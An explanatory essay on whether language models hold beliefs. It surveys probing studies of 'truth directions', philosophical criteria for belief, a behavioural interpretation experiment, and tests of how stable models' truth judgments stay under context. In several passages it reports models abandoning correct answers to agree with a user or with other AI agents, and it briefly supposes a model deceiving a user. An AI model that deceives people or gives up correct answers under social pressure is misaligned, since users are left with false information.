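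Poulis and colleagues show that the result also depends on the layer. They trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on other plain statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers this reversal disappeared, and one direction worked for both plain and negated statements. The early layers seem to hold something like the first number in the worked example, and the middle layers something like the third.

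Around layer 12, the two signals were about equally strong. Bao and colleagues took their readings from Llama-3.1-8B at layers 12 and 13, which may have been halfway through this change, so a later layer might have given better results. But layer choice does not explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of LLaMA-30B, where the change should have been long over, and still found reversed negations.

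Poulis and colleagues also made the statements gradually harder. One statement was that exactly two of the cities Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are German. Judging it requires no new facts, but the model has to recall five locations and keep count. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of just 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain some information about the answer, though in a different direction. Similarly, probes worked for single arithmetic operations such as "37 + 15 = 52" but deteriorated quickly as the expressions got longer.

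They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, which may be too few for such tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. The statements were true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), or by common ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four.

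But the same probes were close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together also handled these cases. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject, and that a probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of the two. This would explain why some studies found a general truth direction and others found separate ones.

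The general directions were good for reading truth but not for changing what a model does. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the subject-specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them slightly less likely. Perhaps the model's answers depend on several narrower representations, and the general direction is only a combination of them. A probe could then read truth accurately from a pattern the model doesn't use, and that pattern would not be a belief in the representational sense.

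All these experiments used models whose activations are open to outside researchers, and the largest have 70 billion weights. The trend in Bao and colleagues' results suggests that stronger models would have more consistent truth directions, but the researchers could not test this on models such as GPT-4. It also remains untested on the commercial models that most people use now.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

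A probe with two answers has to choose one even when the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad think that this is a basic flaw in most of the work on truth directions. They distinguish three cases according to how strongly the model's stored knowledge supports a statement:

- The statement is true for the model if the support for it reaches some threshold.
- It is false for the model if the support for its negation reaches a threshold.
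- It is neither if both fall short.

With an illustrative threshold of 0.8, a statement with support of 0.9 is true for the model. A statement with support of 0.4, whose negation has support of 0.3, is neither true nor false for the model, because the model has too little information. An ordinary probe cannot represent this second case because it assumes that the two values add up to 1.

A related problem is that a probe may learn what the people who labeled its training statements know, rather than what the model represents. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" would be labeled false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training may have no view on it.

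Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used made-up names to write statements that no model could know about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They combined these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence, even with an added procedure that allowed them to abstain.

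The paper's own method uses every token in a statement, not just the last, and is trained to detect truth where the claim is completed, such as at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It trains three separate probes, for true, false and neither, and turns their scores into three probabilities that add up to 1. A further step converts these into a set of possible labels that includes the correct one with a guaranteed frequency. A set with two labels indicates an uncertain prediction. This approach was more accurate than the two-way probes and carried over better to new topics.

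The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. The unknown statements seem to form a separate group off to one side, whereas they would presumably fall between the true and false statements on a single line if the directions were opposites. This is good evidence that models distinguish statements they have no information about from false ones, at least for invented names. But names like "Staakess" and "Marbate" also look odd, so a probe might be detecting unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples of missing knowledge. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examines the related question of how far a probe's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes.

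Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against reading a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. A value of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe is poor. They compare this to forecasting share prices with an uncle who is always wrong. Someone who reverses everything the uncle says will make good forecasts, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, the 0.77 in the worked example is the probe's estimate, calculated from the model's activations, and may not match how sure the model is.

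### Truth, or what people usually say?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Spain". A probe that seems to detect truth might therefore be detecting something that usually accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, appears in textbooks, or is easy to verify online. On a typical set of test statements, a probe for any of these would score about as well as a probe for truth.

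Truth probes detect more than how likely a statement's wording is, and researchers have tested this quite thoroughly. Azaria and Mitchell compared the probabilities that OPT-6.7B assigned to a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". Choosing the more probable version was right 56 percent of the time, against 71 percent for their probe. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect likely text instead of true statements. The training text made no factual claims, and half of it ended in the most likely token and half in the 100th most likely. These probes did well on Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth are strongly correlated (0.95), but did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false, such as those with "not".

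Steering results are less clear. Marks and Tegmark derived a truth direction from statements about cities and added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's verdicts 85 percent of the way to those it gave for true statements. But a direction derived from merely likely text moved them 70 percent of the way, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well. They ran this test only on Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth nearly coincide, so the test does little to separate the two.

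It is harder to rule out that probes detect what people commonly say. Arithmetic can help, because hardly anyone has written that (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on one-step sums also separated true statements about cities from false ones almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.96 in one of the later layers. Popularity is unlikely to explain that result, though some of the sums probably appear in the training text. The longer expressions would be a better test, since the model could not have memorized them, but the probes did badly on those. This might mean that the probes depend on familiarity, or that a small model cannot do the calculation without writing out the steps. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' own answers, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

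Two other papers support the sceptical side. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe would label an error as true if the model had learned it from its training text and recalled it as easily as a fact. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of familiar statements and concludes that representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance. Both conclusions fit the failures on long sums and lists of cities better than they fit the success in moving from number comparisons to Spanish words.

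The researchers most optimistic about truth directions concede part of the objection. Marks and Tegmark write that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot be used to distinguish truth from common belief. Bao and colleagues think probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. Azaria and Mitchell labelled as true the statement that humans have five senses, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this is not clearly true, since people can also sense balance, for example. A probe that detected common opinion would still be scored as correct for classifying the statement as true.

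Someone can know that most people count five senses and still think that most people are wrong. If a model's activations recorded only what most people accept, they would amount to a belief about people, not about the senses. To distinguish these beliefs, researchers would need to test popular misconceptions that the model has enough information to reject. If a probe trained on ordinary facts classed these as false, common opinion could not explain the result.

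## What would count as a belief, and do models meet the tests?

Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but nobody thinks trees have beliefs about it. Likewise, a probe that can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true shows only that the activations carry that information. Philosophers disagree about what else a state needs to count as a belief. Large models do fairly well on one set of tests for belief as representation, though they are weakest on consistency. The most capable models also do well on a test of belief as interpretation, at least for questions with two possible answers. Neither kind of test bears on conscious conviction.

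### Four criteria for belief as representation

Researchers can test whether something inside a network is a belief by listing what beliefs do and checking how much of that it does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes this as a general method, which could pick out desires or intentions with a different list. Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for beliefs are accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Each is a matter of degree, and they think it is more useful to call a state a belief the better it meets the criteria. They accept that models might have no such state, in which case they see little point in describing models as having beliefs.

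Researchers look inside the model because the standard ways of finding out what a person believes work badly on a machine. An economist can learn which of two events someone thinks more likely by offering a dollar if the first happens or a dollar if the second does, and seeing which offer the person takes. To get an exact probability, the economist can ask the person to announce a probability x, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain has a 70 percent chance expects 0.79 dollars from announcing 0.7 and only 0.75 from announcing 0.9, so the person expects to earn the most by answering honestly. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number in a network, and nobody can do the equivalent with a brain.

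Accuracy requires the state to be right where the model ought to know the answer. The state passes if a probe reading it gives high values to "Paris is the capital of France" and low values to "Penguins can fly", and sorts thousands of similar statements equally well. If the values were no better than chance while the model still answered such questions correctly, something other than that state would have to explain the correct answers. The test should use easy questions, which the model can be expected to answer, just as someone decoding an unknown language starts with remarks about rain rather than monetary policy.

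Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, rather than true, since developers could train a model on false texts and so give it beliefs that are false but reasonable given its training. They decided against this because truth is easier to test, and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones. As a result, researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions. They cannot use claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although these are the claims on which people would most like to know a model's beliefs.

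Tree rings record rainfall, but they fail the criterion of use because nothing the tree does depends on that record. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, researchers tell a model in a prompt that it is raining and that it could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards those for a false statement. If the model switches to the newspaper, it was using that internal state, but if it still recommends the umbrella, the state fails the criterion, however accurate it was.

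Real cases are harder to judge. When researchers change a model's internal representation of "People" from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely than "are". A false belief about umbrellas has no such fixed effect, because a system's behavior also depends on its goals. Even a model trying to deceive a user would do so better with true beliefs.

The model also has to use the state as a belief and not as something else. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers lists supposition alongside belief and desire, and argues that researchers need to identify the attitude as well as the proposition. A reader of a detective story can suppose that the butler did it without believing it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models the text "Anna believes the cup is blue;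 in reality it is red". Capable models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world, and the team traced this ability to two separable mechanisms. A researcher whose probe only detected "blue cup" could therefore mistake Anna's belief for the model's.

Coherence means that the state's values fit together. The state should give the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Its values for a statement and its negation should add up to about 1, so it fails if it gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.7 to "Paris is not in France". Coherence also has to extend to combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd, so the values for "the number is even"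 and "the number is odd" should add up to 1.

Requiring perfect coherence would be too strict, since people don't achieve it either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures models against the formal theory and treats departures from it as something to study rather than a reason to abandon the idea of belief.

Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state works across subjects, so a probe fitted to statements about cities should also work on statements about plants. The state fails if researchers have to reverse the direction for some statements, as they did for "smaller than" in LLaMA-2-13B. Herrmann and Levinstein give a largely practical reason for this criterion. They write that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would not know where to look for them on a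 new subject. Failing uniformity therefore counts less against belief than failing the use criterion. We also attribute beliefs about cities and plants to other people without checking whether their brains store both in the same format.

### How large models score

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria, and the results largely favour the view that models have beliefs. They trained linear probes, with controls, on activations from the residual stream (the running list of numbers passed from layer to layer for each token) and from single attention heads (the units that make up the attention mechanism).

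The larger models were strongly sensitive to truth, as the accuracy test requires. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier by Bürger and colleagues, which used activations from layer 12 of a small model, Llama-3-8B, correctly classified about 94 percent of the clear truths and falsehoods in a test set. That layer comes well before the final one, so the model has computed whether a statement is true well before it produces a word in reply.

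Mendozza and Søgaard tested use by steering along the probes' directions, which reliably changed what the models did next. This is the most important of the four results, because a state that a model never uses would not be a belief, however well it matched the facts. But a change in behaviour meets the criterion only if a different belief would produce it, so a switch from the umbrella to the newspaper would count but a switch to gibberish would not. Other studies have had mixed results. Marks and Tegmark moved a model's verdicts in the expected direction, while Ying and colleagues found that steering along the most general truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B made correct answers slightly less likely.

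Mendozza and Søgaard found moderate coherence, using calibrated probes, whose values can serve as probabilities, and testing probes on datasets they were not fitted to. This result is hard to interpret because there is no agreed level of coherence at which a set of states counts as beliefs. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the probes. *Truth is Universal* argues that probes trained only on plain statements misjudge negated ones because the direction that separates true from false differs between the two kinds of statement, though both directions lie in one plane.

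Uniformity depended on how the researchers trained the probes. When the training data covered varied subjects, the truth directions were consistent across domains. This shows that researchers can find a common direction, though perhaps not from statements about cities alone. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion allows for this, since they expect uniformity to look different as methods of reading activations improve.

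Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for single attention heads particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. If moderate coherence is enough for belief, "models have no beliefs" is false of large models in the representational sense, at least for the simple factual statements that make up most of these tests.

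### Predicting answers from one hidden number

Belief as interpretation needs a different test, based on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a simple definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things that fit with it. The study scored models on the accuracy and logical coherence of their multiple-choice answers. Larger Claude models tended to do somewhat better than smaller ones, but the early Claude-1.2 beat every other model in the study on both measures.

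Giving consistent answers to a direct question is an easy test to pass, though, since a recorded message gives the same answer every time. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. On the version of belief as interpretation that Wilder takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the predictions must come from treating the system as a fairly rational agent that believes what it should, given its information and purposes. Without the rationality requirement, any behaviour would fit. For example, a chess player who loses every game could be interpreted as a brilliant player who wants to lose.

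Smolin and Wilder turned this view into an experiment, published in September 2026. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- In kidney screening, the model read a real patient's data from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In Werewolf, it read the transcript of a game between AI models, as one player saw it, and judged whether another player was the werewolf.
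- In forecasting, it read about two conditions of a social science experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

The model answered 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability as a number, two asked for a rougher rating of the probability, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions were in groups of three that should have the same answer. For a patient, the questions in one group amount to these:

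1. Should the patient have a test, if tests are worthwhile whenever the chance of disease exceeds one third?
2. Would you accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise?
3. Should the patient have a test, if missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm?

Let p be the chance that the patient has the disease. The bet wins 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. In the third question, skipping the test has an expected loss of 2p and ordering it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so ordering it is better when p is above one third. A model with a settled belief about the patient should give the same answer to all three questions.

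Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers about a case. The reported probability should scatter around z. For each yes-or-no decision, they used this formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β is positive

The number β sets how sharply the answers change as z rises. "Yes" becomes more likely than "no" at the point where logit(z) = −α/β. In the following invented example, two models both switch at z = 1/3, but one is decisive (α = 2.77, β = 4) and the other is vague (α = 0.35, β = 0.5).

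| Hidden number z | Decisive model's chance of "yes" | Vague model's chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.63 |

A "yes" from the decisive model is good evidence that its z is above one third, which makes its other answers easier to predict, while a "yes" from the vague model is very little evidence about its z. The requirement that β be positive is a rationality condition, because it means that a model never becomes less likely to order a test as its degree of belief in the disease rises.

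They fitted these numbers on about two thirds of the cases and used some of the rest to decide when to stop fitting. On the remaining fifth, they inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict another. For instance, they predicted all thirteen decisions from the answers to the three probability questions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5.

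For highly capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible formula noticeably improved the predictions, so one number per case seems to be enough. For the most capable models, predictions also held up when the fitting data left out a whole style of question, a whole subject area, or both. This is better evidence of belief than the main result, since a statistical model could predict answers to familiar questions by learning the questions' quirks.

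The weaker models often treated equivalent questions differently. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to order a test on the same terms. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a person who dislikes risk might do the same. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. For these models, the reported probability alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. So asking a capable model how likely something is can be a good way to measure what it believes in this sense.

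These results answer a doubt raised by Herrmann and Levinstein, who thought in 2024 that a model's behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs by itself. They also ruled out using bets to reveal beliefs, because a model cannot collect its winnings. Smolin and Wilder's models had no winnings to collect either, but the strongest ones still accepted and refused bets much as their reported probabilities implied.

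The experiment's results may not extend to open-ended questions or long tasks, because each question had only two possible answers and called for a single decision. Smolin and Wilder also kept only the cases in which a program could read all 16 answers. This left 63 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, although the GPT-5.6 models lost almost none. The scores measure coherence rather than accuracy, so a model that was sure the wrong player was the werewolf would score well if it stuck to that suspicion in every answer.

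A spreadsheet that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with a threshold would also answer all the kidney questions consistently, and few people would credit it with beliefs. But it could not play Werewolf, and a defender of belief as interpretation can say that the model's wider range of abilities makes the difference. The method also does not look inside the model, so z summarises answers, and nobody has yet matched it to a pattern in the activations. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

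### Form, meaning and parrots

Some sceptics think that no such experiment could succeed, because a system trained on text lacks something that every belief needs. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an influential argument of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argued that text is linguistic form, whereas meaning connects form to something outside it, so a model trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. In lecture slides on the argument, Bender compares this with how babies learn to talk, which requires interaction and not just hearing a language on television or radio.

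If the argument is right, no pattern of activations is about the city of Riga, so none could be the belief that Riga is the capital of Latvia. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this issue aside, but they describe two replies. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) hold that a word's reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Most people who talk about Aristotle are connected to him only through a long chain of other people's words, and a model trained on those words might refer to him in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) think that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another inside a system, and a model could learn those relations from text.

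The comparison with babies is also weaker now that developers train assistants on people's ratings of their answers. This is a kind of interaction, although a much more limited one than a child has with a parent.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues from cases of novel reference, in which a model uses a new name for something. A library cannot do this, because it only passes on what people have written. If beliefs and intentions best explain the behaviour, it is some evidence that the model has them. The paper concedes that others may prefer to explain it by "representational states" that fall short of beliefs. It also notes that having beliefs does not take great intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have them.

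The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In the passage that introduces the idea, they write that a language model's text is not based on an intent to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Bender and Mitchell each published a clarification in 2026. In the title of hers, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, Mitchell rejects the slogan that the phrase has become. Salvaggio (2026) draws on Mitchell's clarification to read the passage line by line, and takes it to be about what the text is based on, not about the whole system that produces the text.

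Of the three denials, the denial of a world model matters most to whether models have beliefs. A lack of communicative intent is compatible with belief, since Kai believed the fact about snails for days without wanting to tell anyone. Salvaggio defends the denial of a world model by distinguishing the world from the picture of it in people's writing, and thinks that even live train times change little, because they reach the model as more text. But people also get much of their picture of the world from writing, and that picture can still be right or wrong. The probing and steering experiments investigate whether a model has such a picture and uses it.

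Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader the hardest to accept, because companies adjust their models' text to suit an imagined reader. The 2021 paper based all three denials on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio replies that much of the web consists of people sharing their thoughts with others, though the data captures only the form of what they wrote, not their intent.

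The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase described models trained only to predict text, and that today's models are nothing like them. Assistant training makes it harder to deny that a system models its reader. It matters less to whether the system models the world, since most of an assistant's factual information comes from the earlier training on text.

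Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* quotes advice that programmers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone can still tell that it implements understanding. The same advice applies to "truth direction", because using that name assumes what researchers should be trying to prove. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria help researchers follow this advice, since they can test whether a direction is accurate, coherent and in use whatever it is called.

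Shanahan's caution about words like "believes" is similar, and it still applies even if his inference from sequence prediction fails. Levinstein and Herrmann call the arguments that models cannot have beliefs misguided, and regard the question as largely empirical. That is fair to Shanahan's inference, which a well-designed experiment could contradict, but less fair to Bender and Koller, because their argument is partly about what meaning is, which no experiment on a language model can settle by itself.

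### Consciousness and answerability

If a belief must be something its owner can feel, then whether models have beliefs depends on whether they are conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that experience is private, which makes conclusive direct evidence impossible. It instead examines whether models report being conscious and whether their activations mark those reports as true. Researchers can therefore study what a model believes, in the representational sense, about its own consciousness without first deciding whether it is conscious.

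If a belief required a feeling at every moment, most human beliefs wouldn't count, including Kai's about snails. A more careful test requires only that the believer could bring the belief to mind and then feel sure of it. Kai passes this test, but whether a model does is as uncertain as whether it is conscious.

Another proposed requirement is answerability, but this concerns the responsibility people take on when they assert something, not whether they believe it. A two-year-old who thinks there are biscuits in the tin is answerable to nobody and still has the belief. Salvaggio defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text with "no informed intention" and operates "without accountability". A pharmacist who tells a customer the wrong dose has to explain the mistake and may lose their licence. A chatbot that gives the same wrong dose has nothing to lose, and any consequences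 fall on the company or the user. That is a good reason to treat the two pieces of advice differently.

Several philosophers defend the opposite view. Cappelen and Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), argue that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They start from what the systems plainly do, such as answering questions. Answering a question, they reason, implies knowing something, and knowing it implies believing it. A sceptic will probably deny that answering implies knowing, since a recorded train announcement answers questions without knowing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues more cautiously that language models meet the main conditions for representing the world, but finds the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

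Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, programs that use a language model to write down observations and plans and then act on them. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory, to believe something is to have an inner sentence that plays the right role. Language agents fit this theory unusually well because their inner sentences are in English. Functionalists who define the role of belief using everyday psychology should also accept that language agents have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists, who define that role using the scientific study of human minds, may not, because language agents work so differently inside from humans.

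The accounts give these verdicts on the statement that models have no beliefs:

| What belief requires | "Models have no beliefs" is |
|---|---|
| An accurate, coherent and uniform state that the model uses | Mostly false for large models on simple facts |
| Behaviour that fits a rational agent with that belief | False for highly capable models on the tasks tested, closer to true for weak ones |
| The role that belief has in everyday psychology | False, at least for language agents |
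| The role that belief has in the science of human minds | Open |
| Meaning that training on text cannot supply | True |
| A feeling of conviction, actual or potential | True if models are not conscious, otherwise open |
| Being answerable for what one asserts | True at present |

Two of the accounts that favour the statement have odd consequences. If belief requires a meaning that text cannot supply, a model could answer every question about Latvia correctly, book a flight to Riga and correct a user who confused Riga with Tallinn, yet have no beliefs about the country. If belief requires answerability, a new law that held chatbots responsible for their assertions could give them beliefs without any change to their weights.

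## Do these states stay the same when the context, role or training changes?

Someone who believes that Riga is the capital of Latvia still believes it after the conversation turns to football or a friend rephrases the question, though people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. A state in a model that behaved this way would resemble a belief, while one that flipped with the wording would fit the public message that models have no beliefs. Experimental results so far are mixed. Inside a model, basic science facts tend to stay marked as true when the conversation moves to other topics, but the model's answers are fairly easy to shift. False facts that researchers add by further training can be surprisingly hard to remove. Studies of activations are relevant to belief as representation, and studies of answers to belief as interpretation, but neither is relevant to conscious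 conviction.

### How earlier sentences move a probe

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), an early test on models with 7 and 13 billion weights, examined how earlier sentences affect a truth probe's output for a statement. In one example, the model reads a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, then two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and then the answer "June". The premises rule out this answer, so a probe should give "June" a lower value with them than without them.

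On average, the probes' values moved in the correct direction when premises were added. For Llama2-7b, a logistic probe trained without premises gave answers an average value of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 when premises supported them, and 0.24 when premises contradicted them.

The probes did much worse at ignoring irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated premises, and compared the resulting shift with the shift from the real premises:

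error = |p(answer after irrelevant text) − p(answer alone)| / |p(answer after real premises) − p(answer alone)|

The error is the distance irrelevant text moves the probe's value, divided by the distance the real premises move it. If the real premises move the value from 0.50 to 0.78 and gibberish moves it from 0.50 to 0.64, the error is 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5. The probe for Llama2-7b had an error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, so both moved its value about as far as relevant premises did. A probe trained with premises present had errors of 0.52 and 0.58. Some of the instability therefore came from the probe, but random characters still moved the better probe's value about half as far as relevant premises did.

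The same study also found evidence for belief. When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama2-13b's activations for the premises towards "false", the probe's values for the answers those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. The way the model represents one statement thus affects how it represents the next, as it would for a person reasoning from beliefs. Assistant training may change this process. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to whether a premise was described as correct or incorrect, which suggests that it more readily takes earlier assertions as true. This can help the model use what users say about their own symptoms, but it may also lead the model to accept a dose they have misremembered.

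### When a conversation reverses the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's scores through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B. For each yes-or-no question, they subtracted the score for the wrong answer from the score for the right one. For "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", the difference should be positive, because "No" should score higher than "Yes". A negative difference means the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

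Researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe then got ordinary science questions backwards. It might have been tracking the answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one, so the researchers trained a better probe on examples from both normal and opposite days.

They then replayed scripted conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI starts by discussing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The better probe's readings stayed roughly constant on basic science questions but reversed on questions about the topic of each conversation.

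The consciousness result is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about felt experience. The chakra result is clearer evidence of instability. But a story plainly labelled as science fiction had a much weaker effect, so the model doesn't simply absorb whatever it reads. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the conversation cues the model to play a role and that its representations adapt to that role. A probe that works at the start of a chat could therefore mislead researchers later on.

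### How many judgments flip?

*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) counts flipped judgments in sixteen open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Its method, P-StaT, tests whether models still judge true statements to be true when statements that are neither true nor false are counted as true. Some of these are invented, like "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others come from well-known fiction, like "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

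They introduced the disturbance in two ways. In the prompt test, they put 100 such statements before a question asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. In the probe test, they retrained a probe with the extra statements labelled as true. Retraining the probe does not change the model's activations, so a flip in this test means only that the extra statements lie close to true ones in activation space.

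Dies and colleagues give flips as a share of all the true statements they tested, with a maximum of 36.3 percent in the prompt test and 32.7 percent in the probe test. But a judgment can flip only if it was "true" to begin with, and in the prompt test the models initially accepted just 61 percent of the true statements about cities. Calculated from their counts, the shares of initially accepted statements that flipped are:

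| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Prompt, invented | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2% | 0.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Medicines | 6% | 1% | 66% | 60% |
| Word meanings | 47% | 6% | 53% | 45% |

Invented statements caused more flips than fictional ones in every comparison. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters, since a model more easily distinguishes real places from Bikini Bottom, which appeared in its training text, than from the invented Norminsk.

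When statements about invented cities counted as true, the retrained probes rejected only 2 percent of the true statements about cities they had accepted before, yet the same models withdrew more than half of their correct answers about cities after reading 100 invented statements. The prompt test had no control with 100 ordinary sentences, so some of these changes may have come from the length of the prompt. The answer format may also have affected the result, because the models answered by choosing a letter, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models tend to overuse one option.

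### Confident answers under pressure

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a model can look sure of an answer, because it gives the same one every time, and still change it when the context changes. They selected 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after several other AI agents agreed on Palis.

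Xu and colleagues suspected that a model gives up a fact more easily if it knows little else about the subject. They therefore asked about eight related facts for each target fact, on average, and calculated a score:

score = p(target) × [p(neighbour 1) × … × p(neighbour m)]^(1/m)

Each p is the share of attempts in which the model answered correctly. Suppose the model always gets the target right, and its p values for four neighbouring facts are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The score is 0.072^(1/4), or about 0.52. If the last value were 0.9 instead, the score would be about 0.90. Repeating the target question would not reveal this difference.

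The score did predict which answers would stay correct. When other agents gave wrong answers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on the 35 percent of facts with the lowest scores, and by 18 points on the 35 percent with the highest. The other three models showed the same pattern. So coherence, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief, also helps predict stability. Accuracy fell much less than in the first experiment, so that experiment's drop to 33.8 percent is not typical of all misleading contexts. Asking the model to reconsider its answer reduced the 29-point fall to 16, but having it reason step by step before answering sometimes lowered accuracy further.

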